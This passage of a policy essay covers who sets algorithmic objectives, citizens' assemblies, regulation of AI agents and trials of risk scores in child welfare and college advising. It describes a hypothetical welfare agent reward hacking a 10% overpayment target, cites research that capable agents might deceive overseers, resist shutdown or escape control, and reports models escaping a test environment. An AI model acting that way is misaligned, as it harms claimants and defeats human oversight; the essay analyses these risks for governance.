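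For the AFST, a group chosen by lot might include parents who have been through an investigation, adults who grew up in foster care, and call screeners. They could discuss whether court-ordered removal is the right outcome to predict, and how many needless investigations they would accept to find one more child in danger. They wouldn't need to know how the model works to answer either question.

Kasy would also extend democracy to the workplace, where he says the power of capital owners goes largely unquestioned. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests how this might work in Amazon's warehouses. Society would set broad rules on tracking technology, and workers' representatives in each warehouse would supervise its use. The software might then track items instead of people, or allow more time for each task.

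Bogiatzis-Gibbons also proposes a national citizens' assembly on the general purposes of AI, with separate bodies for important sectors such as policing or children's social care. A body for aged care might include older people, care home staff and owners, carers at home, and the companies that sell the tools. It could decide whether to use AI for a given task at all. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out that most existing rules don't address that question, and that asking it late can do harm. In Kentucky, officials withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but social workers didn't get back the skilled parts of the job that it had automated.

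### How the objective changed who got care

Optum's ImpactPro software shows how much can depend on the choice of objective. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied it without naming it. Hospitals use the software to select patients with complex health needs for programmes that give them more attention from nurses and more appointments. The goal was to find those patients, but the software's objective was to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

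The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8.

The software was good at predicting costs, the task its developer had set. At any given score, Black and white patients went on to cost roughly the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper suggests several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own biases. So even a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how sick Black patients are.

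The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients, using the same inputs and method, and changed only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model rated highest.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
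| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those selected, and the model becomes only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Each model is better than the others at predicting the outcome it was built to predict, so the hospital can't use accuracy to choose between them and has to decide which outcome it cares about.

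A better-known figure from the paper, an increase in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate exercise that used the product's own scores, without a new target. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off.

Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of people with the worst predicted health, 29.2% would have been Black. The doctors' discretion made up for only a small part of the effect of the goal chosen for the system at the start.

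This evidence supports Kasy in one respect. A few people at a company chose an outcome that affected a very large number of patients, and the usual accuracy checks gave them no reason to reconsider. But the company doesn't seem to have been defending its interests against those of the patients. When the researchers contacted it, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with them on an index that combined predicted health with predicted costs. Among patients with equal scores, the index reduced the excess of chronic conditions in Black patients by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

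Researchers with unusual access to the data found the problem, and nobody knows whether a panel of patients would have. A panel might still have helped decide how much weight to give health and costs in an index that combines them. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was reasonable, because the programme is partly meant to save money, but patients may not want the same weights as the people who pay for their care.

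People who help to set the goal should also be able to add to the list of possible actions. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, observe that optimisation only compares options that someone has already listed. If the only choice is whether to enrol a patient in the programme, the model will never recommend a free bus to the clinic, even if she costs so little because she has trouble getting there.

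### The public argument over kidneys

The United States has at least one well-documented case of people debating such an objective in public. Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates worked out a new rule for offering donated kidneys to people on the national waiting list. They began in 2004, and the rule took effect on 4 December 2014. Data & Society, introducing a talk by Robinson, describes the process as highly transparent and explicit about hard ethical questions.

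There was no obvious objective to copy from other organs. According to the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022), livers go to patients based on their likelihood of dying on the waiting list. The rule for lungs also includes the likelihood of dying within a year after the transplant. The rule for hearts uses the patient's treatment as a proxy for urgency, so a doctor's choice of treatment can affect the patient's place in the queue.

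The kidney group considered and rejected a score based on how many years of life each transplant would add. Such a score is attractive because it gets the most years of life from a limited number of kidneys, but an invented example shows what people would have to accept in return.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years of life without a transplant | 15 | 5 |
| Expected years of life with a transplant | 35 | 12 |
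| Years gained | 20 | 7 |
| Years already spent waiting | 1 | 6 |

If only one kidney is available, the life-years score ranks the 30-year-old first, because they would gain 13 more years of life from it than the 60-year-old would. A rule based on urgency would favor the 60-year-old, who has less time left without a transplant, and so would a rule based on waiting time. The life-years score targets by effect, whereas the urgency rule targets by risk. The life-years score would also tend to rank people lower if they had other serious illnesses that a new kidney wouldn't cure. Doctors can estimate the numbers in the table, but they can't determine from medical knowledge whether 13 extra years of life justify passing over someone who has waited six times as long.

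An agreed rule also has to work with real patients. NBER's *Allocating Donor Kidneys to Maximize Years of Life Saved* compares several allocation procedures, including one that maximises added years of life. The comparison required studying how patients and their doctors respond to offers, because many turn down a kidney in the hope of a better match. Participants who debate a rule without considering these refusals could choose one that doesn't do what they intended.

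The debate continued after 2014, and in early 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the national rules, ran an exercise on kidney priorities. It involved 431 people from across the transplant community (OPTN, 2022). They used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare goals two at a time and a formula turns their answers into weights. If someone thinks waiting time matters twice as much as medical benefit, and medical benefit three times as much as efficient placement, the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%.

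The kidney case shows that a mixed group can agree on a morally difficult algorithm, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The people on the list all wanted a kidney, and they had doctors and advocates to help make their case. People whom a welfare agency scores for fraud mostly want the agency to leave them alone, and attending a public meeting about fraud could feel risky. The example is therefore more encouraging for programmes like ImpactPro's than for fraud detection. Even with kidneys, the rule could help only people already on the waiting list, although patients whose doctors had never referred them had as much reason to care about access to transplants as anyone in the group.

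### Working out what an agency already values

People may find it difficult to say in the abstract how much one group should count against another. A different method starts with what an agency has already done. Kasy uses a standard formula from welfare economics for the effect of a small change in policy:

dF = Σ ωᵢ × dVᵢ

dVᵢ is the change in person i's welfare, ωᵢ is the weight that society gives to that person, Σ means adding up over everyone, and dF is the overall change. Normally, someone chooses the weights and uses them to find the best policy. Kasy points out that the formula also works in reverse: given a policy, an analyst can find the weights that would justify it. The economists Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight have developed a method for inferring from past allocations how much weight a policy gives each group.

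The weight of at least 12.5 needed to justify choosing A over C in the four-person programme was a very small version of this.

With more people, an analyst can compare whole groups. Suppose a job training programme has 100 places and 200 applicants, 100 from the town and 100 from the countryside. A trial has estimated how much the training would raise each applicant's chance of finding work.

| | Town | Countryside |
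|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Places received | 70 | 30 |
| Smallest gain among those who got a place | 10 points | 5 points |

The programme seems to favour the town, which got most of the places. But a town applicant needed a gain of at least 10 points to get in, while a rural applicant needed only 5. If the agency gave out places in order of weighted gain, the last person admitted from each group must have had about the same weighted gain:

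ω(town) × 10 = ω(countryside) × 5

The weight on rural applicants' gains is therefore twice the weight on town applicants' gains. Town applicants still got more places because more of them had a lot to gain.

It could help to start by telling residents that the current policy counts a rural applicant twice as much as an urban one, and asking whether they agree. They might want equal weights, or they might decide that rural applicants should count for even more because they have fewer other chances.

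The result is only as reliable as the estimated gains, which normally require a trial or another credible way to measure effects. It also assumes that the agency knew roughly who would benefit. If staff had admitted people in the order they applied, the 2-to-1 weight would be accidental. The weights also show what a policy favours, which may be very different from what is fair. Kasy says they can be thought of as measuring social power, since they reflect whose interests the people in charge represent.

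### Slow and often only advisory

Agreeing on the kidney rule took ten years, and patients remained under the old rule throughout. Few agencies could spend that long on each scoring tool. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that democratic decisions can take a lot of resources and wants to limit the number of bodies that make them. One body for children's social care could set the terms for every screening tool in a country, instead of each county starting its own process. Later rounds can also be quicker once an institution exists. The 2022 kidney exercise collected people's views in about eight weeks, although that was only one step in changing the rule.

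That exercise was also only advisory. The 431 participants gave their priorities, and a committee then decided which scenarios analysts should model. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that about 115,000 people were hoping for a kidney, so the committee had good reason not to treat 431 answers as a vote. But if officials can always ignore the result, people will reasonably wonder why they should take part. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that participation has to be binding, because otherwise it can become a cynical way to dispose of people's concerns.

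The kidney exercise suggests a problem with making the result binding, since a small group of volunteers may not represent the patients who didn't volunteer. Random selection would help if the organisers paid people for their time and made it possible for them to attend. An agency that isn't ready to give up the decision could at least commit to publishing its reasons whenever it departs from the result. This is weaker than what Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants, but it would make it harder to quietly ignore people.

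### When the majority wants a harsh goal

Letting the public decide could be worse for the people being scored. Most residents of a county will never face a child welfare investigation or a fraud check, and they might accept many false accusations in return for a few more true ones. Choosing a panel by fair lottery doesn't solve this. If 1% of adults have been through an investigation, a panel of 50 adults drawn at random has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including none of them.

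Kasy would draw members from the stakeholders rather than the whole population, which makes such an outcome much less likely. Someone then has to decide who counts as a stakeholder. Taxpayers have an interest in fraud detection, and so do honest claimants. Bogiatzis-Gibbons admits that it is hard to say exactly who is affected and how much, and would let excluded groups contest their exclusion. The seats should reflect how large a group is and how strongly the system affects it. For example, a county could reserve half of the 50 seats for people who have been investigated or who grew up in families that were.

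Limits on the objective offer further protection. Laufer and colleagues note that designers often use them to guarantee that a decision meets a basic ethical standard. A panel might choose to find as many children in danger as possible while limiting the number of investigations that find nothing wrong. Investigators could then spend time on one more weak case only by taking it from another case.

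A majority that can set an AI system's goal can usually set its limits too, so the firmest limits have to come from courts and constitutions. Amnesty International's proposed ban would be one such limit. A person could support both a ban on fraud scoring and a public process for deciding how hospitals fill their care programmes.

### What legislatures already decide

Elected legislatures exist to settle conflicts between people with different interests, and a panel of 50 has a weaker claim to speak for everyone than a parliament does. Such a panel could also give officials a convenient way to bypass parliament. Bogiatzis-Gibbons acknowledges these objections and replies that citizens' bodies often get their authority from a statute and can have a limited task and term. A national assembly on AI would meet at intervals, partly to avoid competing with parliament.

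Legislatures also tend to set only a broad goal. A law may require a county to protect children without specifying whether to predict removals, injuries or repeat reports, or how many unnecessary investigations are acceptable. Those choices then fall to whoever writes the contract or builds the model. Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks a government agency should need specific legal authority before it uses predictive technology, rather than buying it the way it buys word-processing software. The law would also have to require agencies to disclose what their systems are for and how well they work. Public registers in Helsinki and Amsterdam often state a system's purpose, but many entries lack even basic accuracy figures.

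The legislature could sensibly authorise a use and set its limits, while a body that includes scored people chooses the proxy and the weights. That might work for a county or a public hospital, but it would not cover a private lender or insurer, whose owners set the goal and don't have to give applicants a vote. Kasy's argument applies at least as strongly to these companies, but a law would have to give borrowers and patients a say before any panel could change what the companies' models predict.

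## The case for making rules before more capable agents arrive

A law that gave borrowers and patients a say in companies' models would take years to write and pass. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than six years before its duties for high-risk systems are due to start. People who hold the fifth position want binding rules now, while most software still scores people and recommends steps, because AI agents that also carry out those steps may be in wide use before legislators finish.

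*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to expect more capable agents. An agent needs less staff time than a system that waits for instructions, so it can cut an organisation's costs. It may also find solutions a person wouldn't have thought of. Researchers gain prestige from building more capable agents, armed forces fear falling behind their rivals, and large models sometimes develop useful abilities that nobody designed. None of this makes the outcome inevitable. Chan and colleagues say that handing decisions to such systems would be a collective human choice, and they want people to make it deliberately.

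### Four marks of agency

Chan and colleagues don't sort software into agents and non-agents. They describe four marks, and a system has more agency the more of them it shows:

- **Underspecified instructions.** Someone gives the system a goal without spelling out how to reach it.
- **Direct impact.** The system's actions affect the world with no human stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness.** The system acts as if someone had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
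- **Long-term planning.** The system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far into the future.

The marks of agency matter most in combination. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they only do a fixed job on the product in front of them. The researchers therefore call them autonomous but not agents. Similarly, a benefits computer that stops a payment on a child's eighteenth birthday has a direct impact, but it applies a rule that a legislature wrote.

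### One benefit claim, three systems

Suppose a welfare agency wants to stop overpaying housing benefit. Its records show that a claimant received €1,500 in her bank account last month. The money is a loan from her brother and doesn't affect her entitlement, but the records don't show that.

With a risk score, the software rates her likelihood of an overpayment at 17 out of 20, and a caseworker decides what to do. He might phone her and clear it up in five minutes.

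A recommender compares three steps (doing nothing, requesting bank statements, or calling the person in for an interview) and proposes requesting statements because that has recovered the most money in similar cases. The caseworker can still phone the person instead.

With an agent, the agency sets a target of cutting recorded overpayments by 10% this year and connects the software to its letters, calendar and payment system. The agent sends the claimant a letter with a seven-day deadline, but it goes to an old address. The agent then sends a reminder to the same address and stops her payment on the eighth day. The caseworker first learns that the payment has stopped when the claimant calls because she can't pay her rent.

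| Mark | Risk score | Recommender | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified instructions | Low: it only produces a number | Some: it picks from a list that staff wrote | High: it chooses the steps, wording and deadlines |
| Direct impact | None until staff act | None until staff approve | High: it sends letters and stops payments |
| Goal-directedness | Some: its objective is accurate prediction | More: its objective is money recovered | High: it works towards the 10% target |
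| Long-term planning | Low, unless it predicts years ahead | Low: it proposes one step at a time | High: each step depends on the last |

The agent could meet its target of lowering recorded overpayments by setting short deadlines for answering letters and stopping payments to people who miss them, whether or not those people were entitled to the money. Computer scientists call this reward hacking. Chan and colleagues give the example of a system trained to score points in a boat-racing video game, which drove in circles and got a high score without finishing the race.

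A risk score can also have a bad objective, as ImpactPro's did, but its effects depend on what staff do with it. Here the agent sets the deadlines itself. A caseworker who looks at one file would see an ordinary letter and a missed reply, because the pattern would show up only across thousands of files.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the difficulty of timing rules for new technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built jobs, contracts and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

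A legislator drafting rules for a benefits agent today has to guess whether the main problem will be short deadlines or something nobody has thought of. A few years later, the agency may have closed its phone lines and let its experienced caseworkers go. Withdrawing the agent then might not restore what it replaced, as with Kentucky's fraud system.

Some harms also appear slowly. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States, though no single rent increase would have seemed like a reason to regulate software.

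The dilemma is less severe for some rules than for others. Legislators can require an agency to keep a full log, warn people before stopping a payment, retain enough trained staff to take over, and sign contracts that lapse unless renewed. These duties make sense for both clumsy and very capable agents, so legislators can adopt them without forecasting how capable agents will become. To ban agents above a certain level of capability, they would need a much better idea of where the danger begins.

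Passing rules early doesn't guarantee that they will be in force when people need them. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect, and the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### What the proposals would require

The most drastic proposal addresses the danger of AI agents undermining human control, rather than wrongly stopped benefits. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) discusses "long-term planning agents" that plan much further ahead and better than people do. An agent trained to maximise a reward that humans could withhold would have an incentive to deceive those humans or remove their control if it got the chance.

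Ordinary testing may not reveal whether a sufficiently capable agent would escape human control, because the agent could behave well until it had a real opportunity to escape. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), by Cohen and colleagues, warns that testers can't find out without the risk of giving it that opportunity. The paper concludes that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). It also recommends strict controls on the resources needed to build them, enforced through mandatory reporting.

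A housing benefit agent would probably fall well below that threshold. The people it could harm would need a rule that applies to weaker systems.

Chan and colleagues suggest setting a maximum level of agency for systems in consequential sectors such as finance, health care and criminal justice. Applying that limit would require measuring agency. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring and controlling it directly, as a property separate from intelligence. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, would regulate agents by how far they operate on their own. He objects to the common practice of basing regulation on the computing power behind a model, because an agent may get much of its ability from computation it does while working on a task.

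A limit on how much an AI system may do on its own would suit the housing case better than a limit on computing power. The housing agency could do great damage with even a modest model by connecting it to the payment system. It could also comply with the limit fairly easily by having a person approve each suspension.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the old legal and economic problem of getting someone who acts on your behalf to do what you want. Employers use incentives, monitoring and penalties, but Kolt doubts these will work well on software. A caseworker who carelessly stops payments may lose her job, but an AI agent has no salary or reputation to lose. Designing it to value its own money or freedom could backfire by giving it a reason to resist being switched off. Its mistakes may also come from incompetence, which rewards would not fix.

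Monitoring is expensive when an agent works quickly and at large scale. A second AI system could monitor the agent, but Kolt notes that it could fail in the same ways. He instead calls for new technical and legal infrastructure based on the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability.

Inclusivity means that an agent should serve other people's interests as well as those of the person instructing it. The housing agent could be perfectly loyal to the welfare agency and still treat the claimant badly. Kolt points out that the law already handles divided duties, since a trustee may have to deal impartially with several beneficiaries. He doesn't settle whose interests an AI agent should serve, so his proposal leaves the dispute over who sets the goal unresolved.

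The law of agency may not establish whether the software acts for the caseworker, the welfare agency or the developer. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this debate, the legal scholar Anat Lior wants to amend agency law to recognise computer programs as agents.

For visibility, Kolt draws on *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which proposes identifiers that show when an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and logs of what the agent does. In the housing case, the log would record both letters, the address and the reason for the seven-day deadline. Kolt warns that the reasoning agents often write out as they work may not match how the system reached its decision.

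Logs may also be scattered across several companies' systems if one agent passes work to others. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) rates agents as the type of decision system whose decisions are hardest to reconstruct afterwards. The ratings come from Solozobov's analysis, not from a test on working agents, so they are a reason to run such a test before relying on logs.

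*Law-Following AI* argues that developers should design agents for settings such as government to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws. If the law required a warning before a benefit stopped, the agent would refuse to stop the payment without one. This would work best for precise requirements. If the law required only "reasonable" notice, the agent or its designer would have to decide whether seven days was enough.

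| Proposal | What triggers the rule | Would it cover the housing agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Very capable long-term planning | Probably not |
| Chan and colleagues | A high level of agency in a consequential sector | Yes, if the list of sectors includes welfare |
| Osogami | The extent of autonomous operation | Probably |
| Kolt | Use of an AI agent | Yes |
| *Law-Following AI* | High-stakes use, such as in government | Yes |

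### The United Arab Emirates' two-year plan

On 23 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they make the change.

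In May the Cabinet chose the first services, which cover citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It also approved training for 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026) reports that the minister in charge announced a further phase in June.

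The plan provides for gradual introduction and continuous assessment. Neither Cabinet announcement includes a right to appeal an agent's decision or to have a person review it. Health care is a partial exception, because the Cabinet also approved drafting a federal law on medical AI that will cover liability and patients' rights.

The UAE's 50% target doesn't show how many serious decisions agents will make. A reminder to renew a trade licence and the suspension of a pension could both count as services. The UAE could reach the target mostly with services like the reminder, and few people would object.

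Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless. They describe a single mother whose childcare benefit stops after an agent flags her bank activity. When she appeals, she is passed from one automated system to another. They also stress that a caseworker's mistake hurts one person, while an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. If an agent checked 10,000 claims overnight and wrongly stopped 0.5% of them, 50 households would lose their benefits.

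Their evidence comes from older and simpler systems. Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for supposed debts between 2015 and 2019, and Arkansas and Idaho used algorithms that sharply cut disabled people's home care. These systems had direct and terrible effects but showed little of the other three marks. They are good evidence against automating welfare decisions without a working appeal, but they don't show that an agent would do worse than a fixed formula. An agent might even do better if it could ask the claimant about the €1,500 and understand her answer.

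### Legal and technical clocks

Capable agents already exist. METR, a research organisation, measures agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, though METR considers its measurements unreliable above that length. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

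The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that task length was doubling about every four months. If m is the length of a legal delay in months and d is the doubling time, task length grows over the delay by a factor of

2^(m ÷ d)

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. If the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it would grow 16-fold during that delay, for example from two working days to more than six weeks. At the slower rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months, it would grow about fivefold.

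METR's tasks are mainly software tasks, and nobody has shown that ability in casework grows at the same rate. Casework involves missing papers, frightened people and laws that leave room for judgment. The 16-hour figure also refers to tasks completed successfully only half the time, and no welfare agency could defend stopping payments with a system that fails that often.

The delay does more harm by leaving people unprotected than by making the law out of date. The EU's duties would apply to a benefits agent however capable it was. An agency that introduced such an agent in early 2027 could run it for most of a year before those duties began. The UAE's two years end in April 2028, about four months after the EU's rules for high-risk systems are due to start.

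### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the paper on predictive optimization, think comparisons like this one use the wrong measure of AI's pace. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning it changes society gradually, as earlier important technologies did. They separate three stages, which Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. METR's measure tracks the first stage. People feel the effects in the third, which Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects to take decades.

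A later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists things that slow the third stage: companies have to build products, organisations have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. A welfare agency would have to connect an agent to an old payment system, rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy its auditors. A model's ability to write longer programs would not make any of these steps 16 times faster.

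In radiology, the Mayo Clinic has fitted AI around its doctors. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016.

Limited reliability is another reason to expect slow adoption. Suppose an agent handles a claim in ten steps and gets each step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole claim right only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others ask developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

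On this view, governments have time to learn from real failures. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to keep dangerous AI out of people's hands by restricting who can build it. They argue that such a policy depends on a single chokepoint and fails if that chokepoint does. They prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. For a benefits agency, that might mean emergency payments, staffed appeals and a manual procedure that still works.

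Those measures also need money and rules, and an agency would have to set them up in advance. The two sides therefore disagree less about a benefits agent than about limits on building advanced AI. Kapoor and Narayanan want strict rules on software that makes decisions about people, and would presume most predictive optimization illegitimate, but they do not want to limit AI capability in general.

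Their argument is weaker where a government orders faster adoption. A minister whose performance depends on adopting agents quickly has a reason to override auditors and cautious staff. They also list regulation among the things that slow adoption, so a government that waits to regulate removes one of the constraints they rely on. Institutions also sometimes adopt software before it works well, as hospitals did with the Epic Sepsis Model. Chan and colleagues expect the same cycle of deployment and failure with agents.

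### Does existing law already reach agents?

A different reply is that governments need few new rules because administrative law applies to the agency, whatever tools it uses. An agency that stops a payment still needs legal authority, and often has to give notice, reasons and a chance to object. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. The ruling concerns what happens to the recipient, so a state can't avoid the hearing requirement by delegating the decision to software. European claimants may also be able to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies more clearly to a fully automated suspension of payments than to a credit score.

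The cases that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh cite partly support this reply. Without needing a law on AI agents, courts ordered a halt to the home-care algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho, and a Royal Commission found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

But the remedies came after people had lost care or received demands for money they didn't owe. Robodebt ran for about four years. To challenge a decision, a claimant has to know about it, understand it and have time to fight it. An agent that makes decisions faster than courts can hear cases lengthens the delay between harm and remedy. The best additions to existing law would therefore act before the harm, for example by barring an agent from stopping a payment until someone has reached the claimant.

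### Evidence that could change minds

Cohen and colleagues wouldn't accept a clean test record as proof that a very capable agent was safe, because their argument is that such an agent could pass the tests even if it were unsafe. They would need another kind of assurance, such as an understanding of how the system works that doesn't depend on observing its behavior. This makes their position hard to refute by experiment, which is a good reason to limit the proposed ban to the systems their argument describes.

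The case for limiting agency in welfare or health care is easier to test. Chan and colleagues want to measure agency partly to learn when it is associated with harm. A welfare department could give similar claims to a system that only makes recommendations and to an agent that needs approval before stopping a payment, then compare wrongful suspensions. If the agent did no worse across many offices and several years, a general limit on agency would be hard to justify. The researchers warn that a small study finding no harm doesn't prove a system is safe.

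Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would look doubtful if, within a few years, public agencies handed large numbers of serious decisions to AI agents and kept relying on them for those decisions. Buying the software or announcing a target wouldn't be enough. Fast gains in measured reliability would also count against the forecast, because unreliability is one reason they expect adoption to be slow.

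Relying on existing law works only if a claimant can get a wrong decision reversed in time. A court would need to work out from the records why the agent set a seven-day deadline, and the claimant would need her money back before her landlord evicted her.

The UAE could supply much of this evidence by April 2028. It would have to publish how many decisions its agents made without a person, how many of those decisions caused someone to lose money or legal status, how many people objected, and how long corrections took. It should also check a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged, since few appeals may only mean that people didn't know how to appeal.

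## Whether scores and recommendations improve outcomes

Agencies have used risk scores long enough for researchers to measure how some of the scored people fared. The most reliable studies assign people at random, so the groups differ only by chance. Others compare people on either side of a cut-off, match similar people afterwards, or compare a place before and after a reform. In these studies, something other than the use of scores is more likely to explain the result.

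### A trial in child protection

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from a large Colorado county that uses a tool much like the AFST, with the same 1-to-20 scale and the same predicted outcome, removal from home. Teams of about five social workers read new reports of abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial that randomised households, so that teams could see the scores for some families and not for others. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

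A household stayed in the same trial group if someone reported it again, which matters because most reports concern families the agency already knows. Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested a similar tool in another agency but randomised by day and team, so a family's first report could be handled without scores and its next report with them. Discussions were slightly shorter with scores, but their trial was too small to show whether children were better off.

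Grimon and Mills measured harm with an equally weighted index of six kinds of visit in statewide hospital records. When teams could see the scores, the index was lower by 0.05 standard deviations, which measure how widely the children's results vary. The p-value was 0.046, meaning that if the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children.

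| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without scores | Change with scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority (such as emergencies) | 543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 79 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.585 |

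All six outcomes fell, but none of the decreases was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For injuries, the data are compatible with anything from about 43% fewer visits to 2% more. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the way of combining them. Several other ways of combining them gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.100. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, the share of children with extremely high harm fell from about 15 to 6 in 1,000.

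The trial detected no change in removals or repeat reports. It was too small to provide much evidence about removals, because it had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change.

The results on race are promising but uncertain. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With the tool, the rates were similar. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others also appeared to shrink by 50% to 80%. An early version of the paper reported that these reductions were jointly highly significant, but the researchers later traced that result to a software error, and the corrected estimates aren't statistically distinguishable from zero.

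The tool's lead developer, Rhema Vaithianathan, helps to run the research programme that the study belongs to. Her involvement is less worrying because the researchers registered the trial in advance and used records that the developers didn't have, but another team should repeat the trial elsewhere.

The evidence on the AFST itself is weaker. Grimon and Mills cite two studies whose designs are close to a before-and-after comparison. Both found smaller racial gaps in how the agency treated families, but their results for children's welfare were less clear.

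### Advising at eleven universities

The six-year trial at Georgia State University was part of a larger experiment, which found no effect on graduation. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) followed 10,037 students at 11 American public universities. All came from low-income families or were the first in their family to go to college. Half got only the usual advising, while the other half also got a dedicated adviser, a personal degree plan, and outreach prompted partly by software alerts.

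| Group | Students | Graduated with usual advising | Graduated with extra advising |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 universities | 10,037 | 70% | 70% |
| Georgia State | 964 | 61% | 68% |
| Black students at Georgia State | 418 | 55% | 70% |
| Other students at Georgia State | 520 | 68% | 69% |

Liu and colleagues quote the seven-point gain at Georgia State, and there are good reasons to think it is real. Georgia State led the project and kept the programme going for six years, while the other universities stopped after three. The gain was also concentrated among Black students, who received relatively more of the extra advising.

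But some of Georgia State's result could be luck. Its p-value was 0.018. If the advising had no effect at any of the 11 universities, there would still be about an 18% chance (1 − 0.982¹¹) that at least one would show a result that strong. At the University of California, Riverside, the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled was five percentage points lower with the extra advising.

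Even if the whole gain is real, the trial doesn't show that the software caused it. Most of the dedicated advisers started with 150 students or fewer, far below the usual caseload, and might have done as well with a list of students who had missed classes instead of the software. To test the software, a university would have to give every student the same advisers and send alerts about only half of the students.

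### Dropout warnings in schools

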